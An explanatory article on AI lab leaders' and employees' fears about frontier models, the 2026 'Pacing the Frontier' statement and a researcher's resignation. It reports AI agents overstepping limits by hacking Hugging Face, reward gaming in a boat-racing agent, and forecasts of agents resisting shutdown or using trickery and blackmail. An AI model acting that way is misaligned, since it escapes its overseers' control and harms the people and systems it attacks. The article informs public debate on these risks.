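# What worries the leaders of AI labs about increasingly capable models

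## Who speaks for the AI labs, and what do they mean by more capable models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies, usually called labs, can train one, because training takes enormous computing power. Leaders of five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) talk publicly about the dangers of what they build, and some have named human extinction as a possible outcome. In 2026, several wrote that models had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the industry should slow down.

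### The people and their posts

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of models. Sam Altman is its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and its president, runs daily operations, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, based on reporting by The Verge.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, is its chief executive. Two other co-founders also speak for the company. Jared Kaplan, a physicist by training, is its chief science officer, and Jack Clark, a former journalist, writes the newsletter Import AI.

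Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis was chief executive of the merged lab, Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, abolished that title. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the lab day to day. So Hassabis was in charge of building the Gemini models when he made his remarks from before August, and he made the later ones as an adviser. Legg is chief AGI scientist and leads the technical safety teams. Google DeepMind defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

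Meta's chief executive is Mark Zuckerberg. Alexandr Wang, who joined in June 2025, is chief AI officer and runs Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every field.

Elon Musk founded xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and merged it with his rocket company SpaceX early in 2026. The business was renamed SpaceXAI in July. In October, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", Musk announced that the name would change to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, and the AI division has its own president, Michael Nicolls. Like Zuckerberg, Musk runs a large company that includes an AI lab, while Pachocki's whole job is research.

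### How developers make a frontier model

The core of a frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, takes a network that produces gibberish and trains it to produce fluent text. A program feeds the network a stretch of writing, reads off the probability the network gives each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), and checks which word came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right word, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats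 this with more text. After trillions of words, the network predicts well and has also learned grammar, facts, programming conventions and a good deal about how people reason.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check or another model scores the attempt, and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Labs also use this method to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The stages after pretraining can go quickly. PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi* reproduces a post of 25 May 2026 in which Musk announced that a new Grok foundation model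 had finished training, that fine-tuning was under way, and that reinforcement learning would begin within days. He expected to release the model to the public in two to three weeks.

Reinforcement learning shapes a model's behavior as well as its skills. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026, Pachocki describes how OpenAI and its competitors do this. A grader, usually itself an AI, compares the model's actions with a written specification or "constitution", and the training rewards the actions that fit. He calls the method very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training didn't cover. Developers can also write training documents that steer a model toward patterns of good behavior, but he says that enough later training on very hard objectives can teach the model to reason its way around those patterns whenever they get in the way of the goal.

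Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the scoring. The model's abilities, such as translating a letter or finding a flaw in a program, come out of repeated adjustment during training, not rules that someone wrote. That is why Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained network, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. Pachocki also writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and that results become harder to interpret as models improve. This is awkward for a chief scientist to admit about his own product, which is a reason to take it seriously, but he gives no example of such a surprise.

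Developers measure many abilities separately, and a "more capable" model may have gained a great deal on one and little on another. This is partly a result of current training, which according to Pachocki improves skills that are easy to score faster than skills that are hard to quantify. Developers also choose which abilities to prioritize. Pachocki writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but gives priority to automating AI research, including research on safety. A model can become very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

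Wang sounds more certain about what models can do now. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that coding is "nearly solved" and that models now need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", rather than more intelligence, to surpass humanity in every field. Pachocki thinks it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable a model is. If Pachocki is right, nobody can be as sure as Wang sounds about which gaps remain.

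### Capability, propensity and alignment

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it is given a task and tries, whether or not it ever uses them otherwise. Tests can underestimate these capabilities, because a poor result may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

Propensity is what a model tends to do of its own accord. Two office workers may be equally able to read the email on a colleague's unlocked screen, but one never looks and the other looks whenever the room is empty. Propensity is harder to measure than capability, because a tester has to watch what the model does when it has a choice, and a model may behave differently when there are signs of a test.

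Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, and to hold to sound values in new situations. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably when its objectives are unclear or in conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose parents ask a babysitter to have the children in bed by eight. She shows goal alignment if she tries to get them to bed on time, and value alignment if she sets bedtime aside and phones the parents when a child runs a fever. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run, and adds that it must hold whether or not the AI believes people are supervising it.

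The leaders' worry usually combines these terms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, discusses an incident that year in which a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was small, but he worries that a group with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. Pachocki, writing about the same incident, notes that the agents did not try to trick people into giving them access, though they overstepped other limits. A model's propensities can differ from one kind of temptation to the next, so good behavior under one is weak evidence of good behavior under the others.

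### What each kind of statement can show

Most of what the public knows about these leaders' views comes from essays they sign. An essay is good evidence of the position its author is willing to defend in public, in carefully chosen words, but weaker evidence for the facts behind that position. Pachocki writes that "internal results" lead him to expect progress to continue at its present speed, to the point where AI drives its own development, but the essay does not include those results. He also has a commercial interest. OpenAI had introduced GPT‑6 Astra three days before the essay came out, and in it he describes that model as significantly better aligned than an earlier one. Leaders also sometimes describe other people's beliefs. Clark wrote in *Import AI 410* that many people who go into AI policy are convinced that badly managed AI could literally end the world, and quoting this as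 his own forecast would be a mistake.

Making false statements is riskier in testimony, because lying to Congress is a crime and legislators can ask questions the witness did not choose. Amodei submitted written testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee in July 2023. But witnesses also want to persuade, and Amodei now cites that testimony as an example of Anthropic's advocacy for regulation.

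Interviews can draw out views that an essay would leave out, because a journalist picks the questions, but most readers see only a few words second-hand. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* relays a Financial Times article in which Legg called Amodei's proposal to slow down "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". Those quotations don't show whether Legg would slow his own lab. Numbers also lose meaning when repeated without their definitions. Legg has long given a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, by which he means an AI that can handle the standard cognitive tasks of a human being. That is a much lower bar than superintelligence.

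The main kinds of company document are safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. A system card reports on a particular model's abilities, tests and risks. OpenAI's assessment of GPT‑6 Astra, for instance, describes a significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities and stronger safeguards against misuse and misalignment, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Outsiders can compare these documents with what the company later does, which most speeches don't allow. But the company writes the policy, can revise it, and decides which test results to publish. Because many people draft these documents, they are also poor evidence of what any one leader believes.

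Reports of private remarks can reveal what a leader would not say in public, but they are the hardest to check. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Musk had renamed a group chat of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The same month, in public, he sounded optimistic about renting computing capacity to Anthropic, one of the competitors in question. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) describes both, and notes that the Times put Google's payments to SpaceX at about $800 million a month while a regulatory filing put them at $920 million. The contract allows lower fees for reduced capacity, so both numbers may be right, but only the filing shows where its number comes from. Companies occasionally publish internal messages themselves. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff by email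 that Hassabis saw the company as standing in the foothills of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to surpass human understanding. Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'* reports that Google then put the email on its blog, so Pichai may have written it with a public audience in mind.

### Ten years of public worry

In 2016 Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine learning. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid breaking things, or switch off its own vision so that it wouldn't find any mess.

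By 2023 the discussion was about humanity's survival. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for at least six months, and Musk signed it. Amodei now argues that a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about misbehaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it.

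The essays of 2026 are longer and deal more with what the labs themselves should do. Amodei opened the year with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a survey of the risks. On 6 September, Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns in *An Alien Mind*. Later that month, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside assessors work inside the labs with access like that of employees. In late November, Wang warned against handing society over to AI in "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law to limit the speed of development and listed the steps Anthropic had already taken without one.

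## How do leaders describe the fears of the people building these systems, and do employees agree?

Pachocki, Clark and Amodei have each written about how they came to fear what they were building, and none of them traces the fear to an accident. The employees who speak up mostly agree with them about the danger but disagree about whether the companies are behaving responsibly. That disagreement became public in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic.

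### What set off the leaders' fear

Pachocki says that in mid-2023, OpenAI researchers on a project called RLSlow got the first results that made them confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office. He recalls that they were trying to take in the "sobering fact" that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert other people, rather than thinking about benchmark scores or products.

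He published this memory three years later, in an essay that argues for restraint, so he may describe the fear as more serious than it felt at the time. The fear did not change OpenAI's direction. The company built products on the method, and Pachocki writes that it now aims its research at AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

Clark's fear grew over years as he watched researchers apply more and more computing power to their models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalls joining OpenAI soon after its founding. In the days of GPT-1 and GPT-2, two early language models, he would walk around the office with Amodei, feeling that they could see something coming that others didn't know about. They were "a little frightened". Since then the scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's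 prediction error to its size and the computing power and data used to train it, have kept holding. Clark says he has often phoned Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he is worried that Amodei continues to be right. Amodei answers that there is very little time.

By the time of the speech Clark was "deeply afraid", and he pointed to two recent developments. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its testers had found a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning behavior that suggests a model is taking into account that it is an AI. Models had also begun to write useful parts of the tools and training systems for their successors. Clark compares humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark really were creatures. He says his argument doesn't depend on the models being alive, and their behavior might be an odd imitation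 of a person. He is scared because something complicated is going on inside the system and nobody can fully explain or predict it.

He also tells the story of a program that he and Amodei trained to play a boat-racing video game and described in a December 2016 blog post. The program was rewarded for its score, and it learned to circle in the middle of the course, hitting the same barrel again and again and setting the boat on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Amodei said at the time that he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem. Clark sees no difference between that program and a chatbot trained to maximize some imperfect measure of helpfulness. If he is right, the same flaw remains nine years later in far more capable systems.

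Amodei was already working on the risks of AI in 2016, and he writes that the lack of easy answers made the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" more urgent. He decided that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, rejecting some people's view that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. That reasoning led him to help found Anthropic. It is a convenient conclusion for someone who wants to keep building, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

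Altman wrote in a 2023 blog post that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", a line that The Irish Times quotes in its reprint of a New York Times article. His remarks of July 2026 came after OpenAI models under test broke out of their limits and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure of the incident, he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The next day he said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In these remarks Altman is judging whether society is ready, while Clark and Pachocki describe a feeling.

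### What more than a thousand employees signed

On 28 July 2026, the day of Altman's podcast, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow all frontier AI development together. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, both technical and political.

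The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the statement, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

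Amodei signed with four of his co-founders, including Kaplan and Clark. At OpenAI, Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, signed as individuals. The best-known signatories from the other labs are Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment at Google. Amodei is the only chief executive among the first twenty people on the list.

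On the evening of the launch, 1,134 people had signed, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The total soon reached 1,171. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) put the number of "verified signatories" at 1,273 two days after the launch. By September the total had passed 1,300.

Outsiders have to take much of that verification on trust. *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list from launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who give only an employer. The organizers did at least handle some entries by hand. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an OpenAI employee known online as roon, who signed with a real name and says the organizers decided the pseudonym was cooler.

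Seventy of the first signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and many are much blunter than the statement. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with ten years in the field, writes that she has been "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", however often she updates her predictions. Since progress keeps surprising her by being faster than she expected, she is probably still underestimating it. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, who has spent three years testing model capabilities, calls the recent pace "a shock". Max Kaufmann of Anthropic says he is "personally quite scared", and David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is "quite afraid" of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

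Some of them, like Clark, describe a trend they see up close, and they explain how it has changed their own jobs. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, writes that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. A year earlier, his colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code and asked Claude for additions. Now he gives high-level instructions and Claude runs the experiments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder.

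Others signed while doubting that there was any emergency. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks the most likely outcomes are good. Danny Sawyer of Google warns that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a researched plan than one improvised in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reasonably took such comments as evidence that the signatories disagree. They do agree that somebody should develop a way to slow AI development, but readers can't infer from a signature alone whether the signer is terrified or merely prudent.

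### A resignation, and the talk that followed

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. He wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views, and its reporter described it as another doomsday post that would leave the public anxious and unsure what to do.

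Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon wrote that OpenAI staff had not deeply internalized what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic staff understood the risks well but were racing to get there first on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake, and said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such a technology.

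Amodei disputes that theory of Anthropic's motives. In November he wrote that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that competitors feel obliged to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the example works best when it comes from the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The two men are therefore closer on the facts than they sound, but Coxon thinks Anthropic's part in the acceleration outweighs the good example, and Amodei thinks the reverse.

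The Hugging Face hack mattered more to Coxon than to Pachocki or Clark. He said in an interview that such events had heightened his concern that models were developing faster than companies could control them. But he called his decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

Two of his colleagues replied publicly within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction,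 and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers only have methods that nudge AIs towards better behavior.

Coxon said something "could" happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability, but for a period about six years longer. His figure is a personal estimate of an event with no precedent. Neither said extinction was the likely outcome.

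The New York Times then asked a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google what their colleagues were saying. In a group chat at Anthropic, one person wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another that he had taken the group chat public and that this was good. Staff at all four companies discussed the post in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Six of the employees said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Nine described earlier gatherings in July, after the Hugging Face hack, where many agreed that the companies were building AI too fast. Two mentioned a joke that people had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

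Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold their companies to their safety commitments, and urged those who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, through near-term risks, long-term risks or both. Connor Leahy, who directs the US branch of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or extreme.

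### Do executives sound calmer in public than in private?

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers above him choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. Outsiders can't verify the private conversations, but they can check the public statements.

In their signed essays, the leaders are not trying to reassure anyone. Eleven months before Coxon quit, Clark said he was deeply afraid. Two days before Coxon quit, Pachocki wrote that he was concerned no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In January, Amodei opened *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence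 without destroying themselves.

In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary report that Google, when asked about *Pacing the Frontier*, said it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". Meta declined to comment. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" acceleration might be so fast that the world would need to pace it. That same week, its chief executive was discussing whether that point was near.

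The employees' carefully worded statement begins with the dramatically better future that AI could help create, and then adds, "that outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction, objected to that sentence. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilization. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and it would look bad for the engineers to start a joint statement with how much the bridge might improve commuting. Mowshowitz also found the sentence the most soft-pedaled in the statement and wished it were stronger, but he thinks the text is deliberately and rightly ambiguous, since a franker one would have had fewer signatures.

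The best evidence of what an executive tells his own staff comes from the week of Coxon's resignation. Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognized safety standards existed, according to two people who attended. Pachocki had published almost the same hope on OpenAI's website that Sunday. On the Saturday after the meeting, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman publicly agreed with it, adding that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, as TheWrap reports. Altman's private message matched his public one, but a company-wide meeting is not very private. Executives know that such remarks leak, and Bloomberg and then The New York Times reported these.

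Amodei and the people who work for him do describe the danger differently. He wrote in November that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small", and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Hubinger, who leads work that this would depend on, says there is no plan yet for superintelligence. They can both be right, since Amodei is describing what good choices could achieve and Hubinger is describing the current situation, but their statements give very different impressions of the danger.

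Some testimony also supports Coxon's claim about what people say in private. Axios reporters talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly spooked. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that most industry leaders put an uncomfortably high probability on things going terribly wrong. Marks's remark about seniority also supports the claim. None of this identifies a particular executive who says one thing to journalists and another in private. Coxon is probably right about press comments and company statements, where caution is part of the job, but he understates how alarming the leaders' own essays already were.

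As of 9 September, Anthropic had issued no corporate response to Coxon's resignation, according to The Next Web. Amodei's essay three days later shares much of Coxon's concern about speed, but it is a proposal for the industry. Musk's public reaction to the essay was "Dario is right."

### Who signs, who leaves and who talks

The signatories are a small share of the workforce. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduces, divided each company's signatures as of the evening of 28 July by its headcount on LinkedIn. He got 546 of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8 per cent), 350 of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 of 10,219 at Google DeepMind (1.9 per cent), or about 4 per cent overall.

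These shares are rough. LinkedIn headcounts include sales, legal and office staff, so the proportion among researchers may well be higher. The figure for Google DeepMind is too high, because the signatories who list Google as their employer include people from other parts of the company, such as a security officer in its cloud business. The 96 per cent who hadn't signed by the first evening were not necessarily opposed. Some hadn't heard of it, some may have thought it too weak, and others may have preferred not to put their names on a list their managers could read.

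Anthropic supplied 533 of the first 1,134 signatures, close to half, from the smallest workforce of the three that Trask counted. Meta supplied 62, and Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Part of the difference is that signing was easier at some companies, since an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Amodei also writes that many of the thousands of people who joined Anthropic did so because of its reputation for some responsible practice, so a good number of its staff were worried before they arrived. Their opinions are therefore weaker evidence of how building frontier models affects people than the same opinions from employees of a company that attracts the unworried.

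Trask's numbers can't show whether Marks is right that fear rises with seniority. Famous names are certainly overrepresented on the list, but Mowshowitz thinks the organizers focused on senior staff. If so, senior staff would be overrepresented even if junior staff were equally afraid.

Resignations give an even more selective picture of what employees think. People who are content with the work don't write posts about staying, so the public hears from people like Coxon and from the colleagues who feel moved to answer him. Those who stay also have a financial interest in what they say. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion according to Nolan, and frightening remarks could put off investors. Critics suspect instead that such warnings advertise how powerful the products are. It is therefore hard to tell whether the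 money at stake gives staff more reason to understate their fears or to exaggerate them.

The dozen employees who described private chats to The New York Times likely wanted those chats to be public. Their account is good evidence that these conversations took place at four companies, but weak evidence of how many colleagues took part or what was said in the group chats of people who thought Coxon was being hysterical.

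A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled people who publish on machine learning, most of whom have never worked at a frontier lab. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is close to 10 per cent, but it covers only the next ten years.

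## Which dangers do lab leaders name, and which worry them most?

Nearly all the leaders name both misuse, which means people using AI to do harm, and loss of control, which means AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them in ways those people can't stop. The leaders differ over which worries them more, and the emphasis has shifted. In July 2025 Altman worried more about misuse. By September 2026 Pachocki and Amodei were writing mostly about loss of control, and both pointed to that summer's attack on Hugging Face.

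### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Amodei names the most dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he begins by defining what worries him, which he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what a security official should tell the head of state if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which printed long extracts from the essay.

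Amodei names five categories of risk. The first, which he calls autonomy risks, is that highly capable models might have hostile or simply strange aims of their own. Even if the models are obedient, a terrorist could use a few of them to cause mass destruction, or a dictator could use all of them to take power. Models that only do ordinary paid work might still put a large part of the population out of a job. Finally, such rapid change could have side effects that nobody has foreseen.

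Among the ways people could misuse AI, biology worries Amodei "by far" the most, because an attack could kill so many people and is so hard to defend against. This comparison doesn't include loss of control or unemployment. He thinks AI would help unskilled attackers the most. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes possible, but that small chances, added up across millions of people and a few years, create a serious risk of an attack with casualties in the millions or more. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, the chance that at least one would try within three years would be about 95 per cent. The attempt could still fail, and the attacker would still have to do laboratory work that a chatbot can't do for him.

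On the danger of AI being used to seize power, Amodei writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and names China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He considers AI companies the next tier of risk, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. They could, for example, use their products to brainwash their customers.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that Amodei had been giving these warnings for years, and that the essay sometimes used starker language or shorter timelines. The most quoted forecast was that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

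### Altman's three categories and Hassabis's two

In July 2025, a banker at a conference asked Altman what kept him up at night (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). The first of the "scary categories" he listed is an enemy who gets superintelligence before the rest of the world has a version strong enough to defend itself, and who uses it to design a bioweapon, take down the power grid or steal everyone's money. The second is loss of control, which he compared to a science-fiction film in which the AI won't let anyone turn it off. He said this worried him less than the first but would be very grave if it happened.

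In Altman's third category, models become so much smarter than people, and people rely on them so heavily, that society drifts in a direction nobody chose, without anyone intending harm. He compared this to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, a human and a computer together played better than either one alone. Then the programs got so strong that the human only made them worse. Altman said the partnership's advantage lasted two or three months. It lasted years, but he was right about how it ended. He also imagined a president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations but can't understand them. Even if following them were the right decision every time, society would have handed a large part of its decision-making to a system it doesn't understand.

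The Washington Times (2025) read this third category as the one that troubled Altman most, because he offered comfort about the other two but not this one. The transcript only partly supports that reading. He did say that OpenAI was studying the short-term version, young people who feel they can't make a decision without ChatGPT. He also offered little comfort about the first category, saying that OpenAI kept warning about it and the world was not taking it seriously. That afternoon, he said he was terrified by something more ordinary, that some banks still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity even though AI can copy voices.

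Hassabis has mostly named two dangers. On the American television programme 60 Minutes in April 2025, he described them as bad actors who use AI for harm, and systems so autonomous and powerful that people may not be able to keep control of them. He named the same two dangers to the BBC at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. He also told 60 Minutes that the race between developers might tempt some of them to cut corners on safety.

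### How Pachocki joins misuse to loss of control

In September 2026, Pachocki described dangers that don't fit neatly into Altman's first two categories. He writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. If a criminal trains one of these agents to do harm and releases it, Pachocki expects it to go beyond what the criminal wanted, because an agent trained to be malicious in one way is likely to become malicious in others. Misuse would then lead to loss of control. He also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to get people to help them through bargaining, trickery or blackmail.

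Pachocki gives engineered pathogens a single sentence, though they are at the centre of Amodei's fears about misuse. The difference probably reflects the two men's jobs and training as well as the risks. Amodei is a biologist by training, while Pachocki runs research on models that had just shown what they could do to a computer network. Pachocki's essay is also about the one of OpenAI's three stated priorities that he calls by far the most urgent, getting through the next few years of AI progress with people still involved in it.

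### Jobs, power and the race

The leaders disagree more about jobs than about weapons. Altman told the bankers that entire classes of jobs would disappear, including customer support, but he expects people to invent new work as they always have. He also said that nobody, including him, can predict how the economy will respond. Amodei agrees that the economy will adapt eventually, but he thinks the change will come too quickly for many people and wants governments to redistribute some of the gains. Pachocki writes of a world where AI could perform most tasks, and says society will have to "enshrine an intrinsic value to being human".

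Pachocki and Amodei both fear that AI will concentrate power. Pachocki says a few people with a large computer will be able to carry out projects that once needed thousands of experts, and will no longer need those experts' cooperation. This fear conflicts with the fear of terrorism, because the risk of a lone attacker is a reason to keep the strongest models from the public, while the risk of a monopoly is a reason to give everyone access. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the leaders' competing plans for Washington as a clash over whether to spread powerful AI or contain it. Altman's first category points towards spreading it, since the enemy he describes wins only if the rest of the world has nothing to defend itself with.

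The leaders think race pressure makes the other dangers worse. In January Amodei called the money a trap, writing that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and that civilization will therefore find it very hard to restrain AI at all. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September executives were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field, since none of them thought they could safely slow down alone. A commentary in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that Amodei treats the commercial race as an outside force, when leaders like him chose it. That's a fair complaint about how Anthropic entered the race, but it is less persuasive about how to get out, because the other companies would continue if one stopped.

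### Should people hand decisions to AI?

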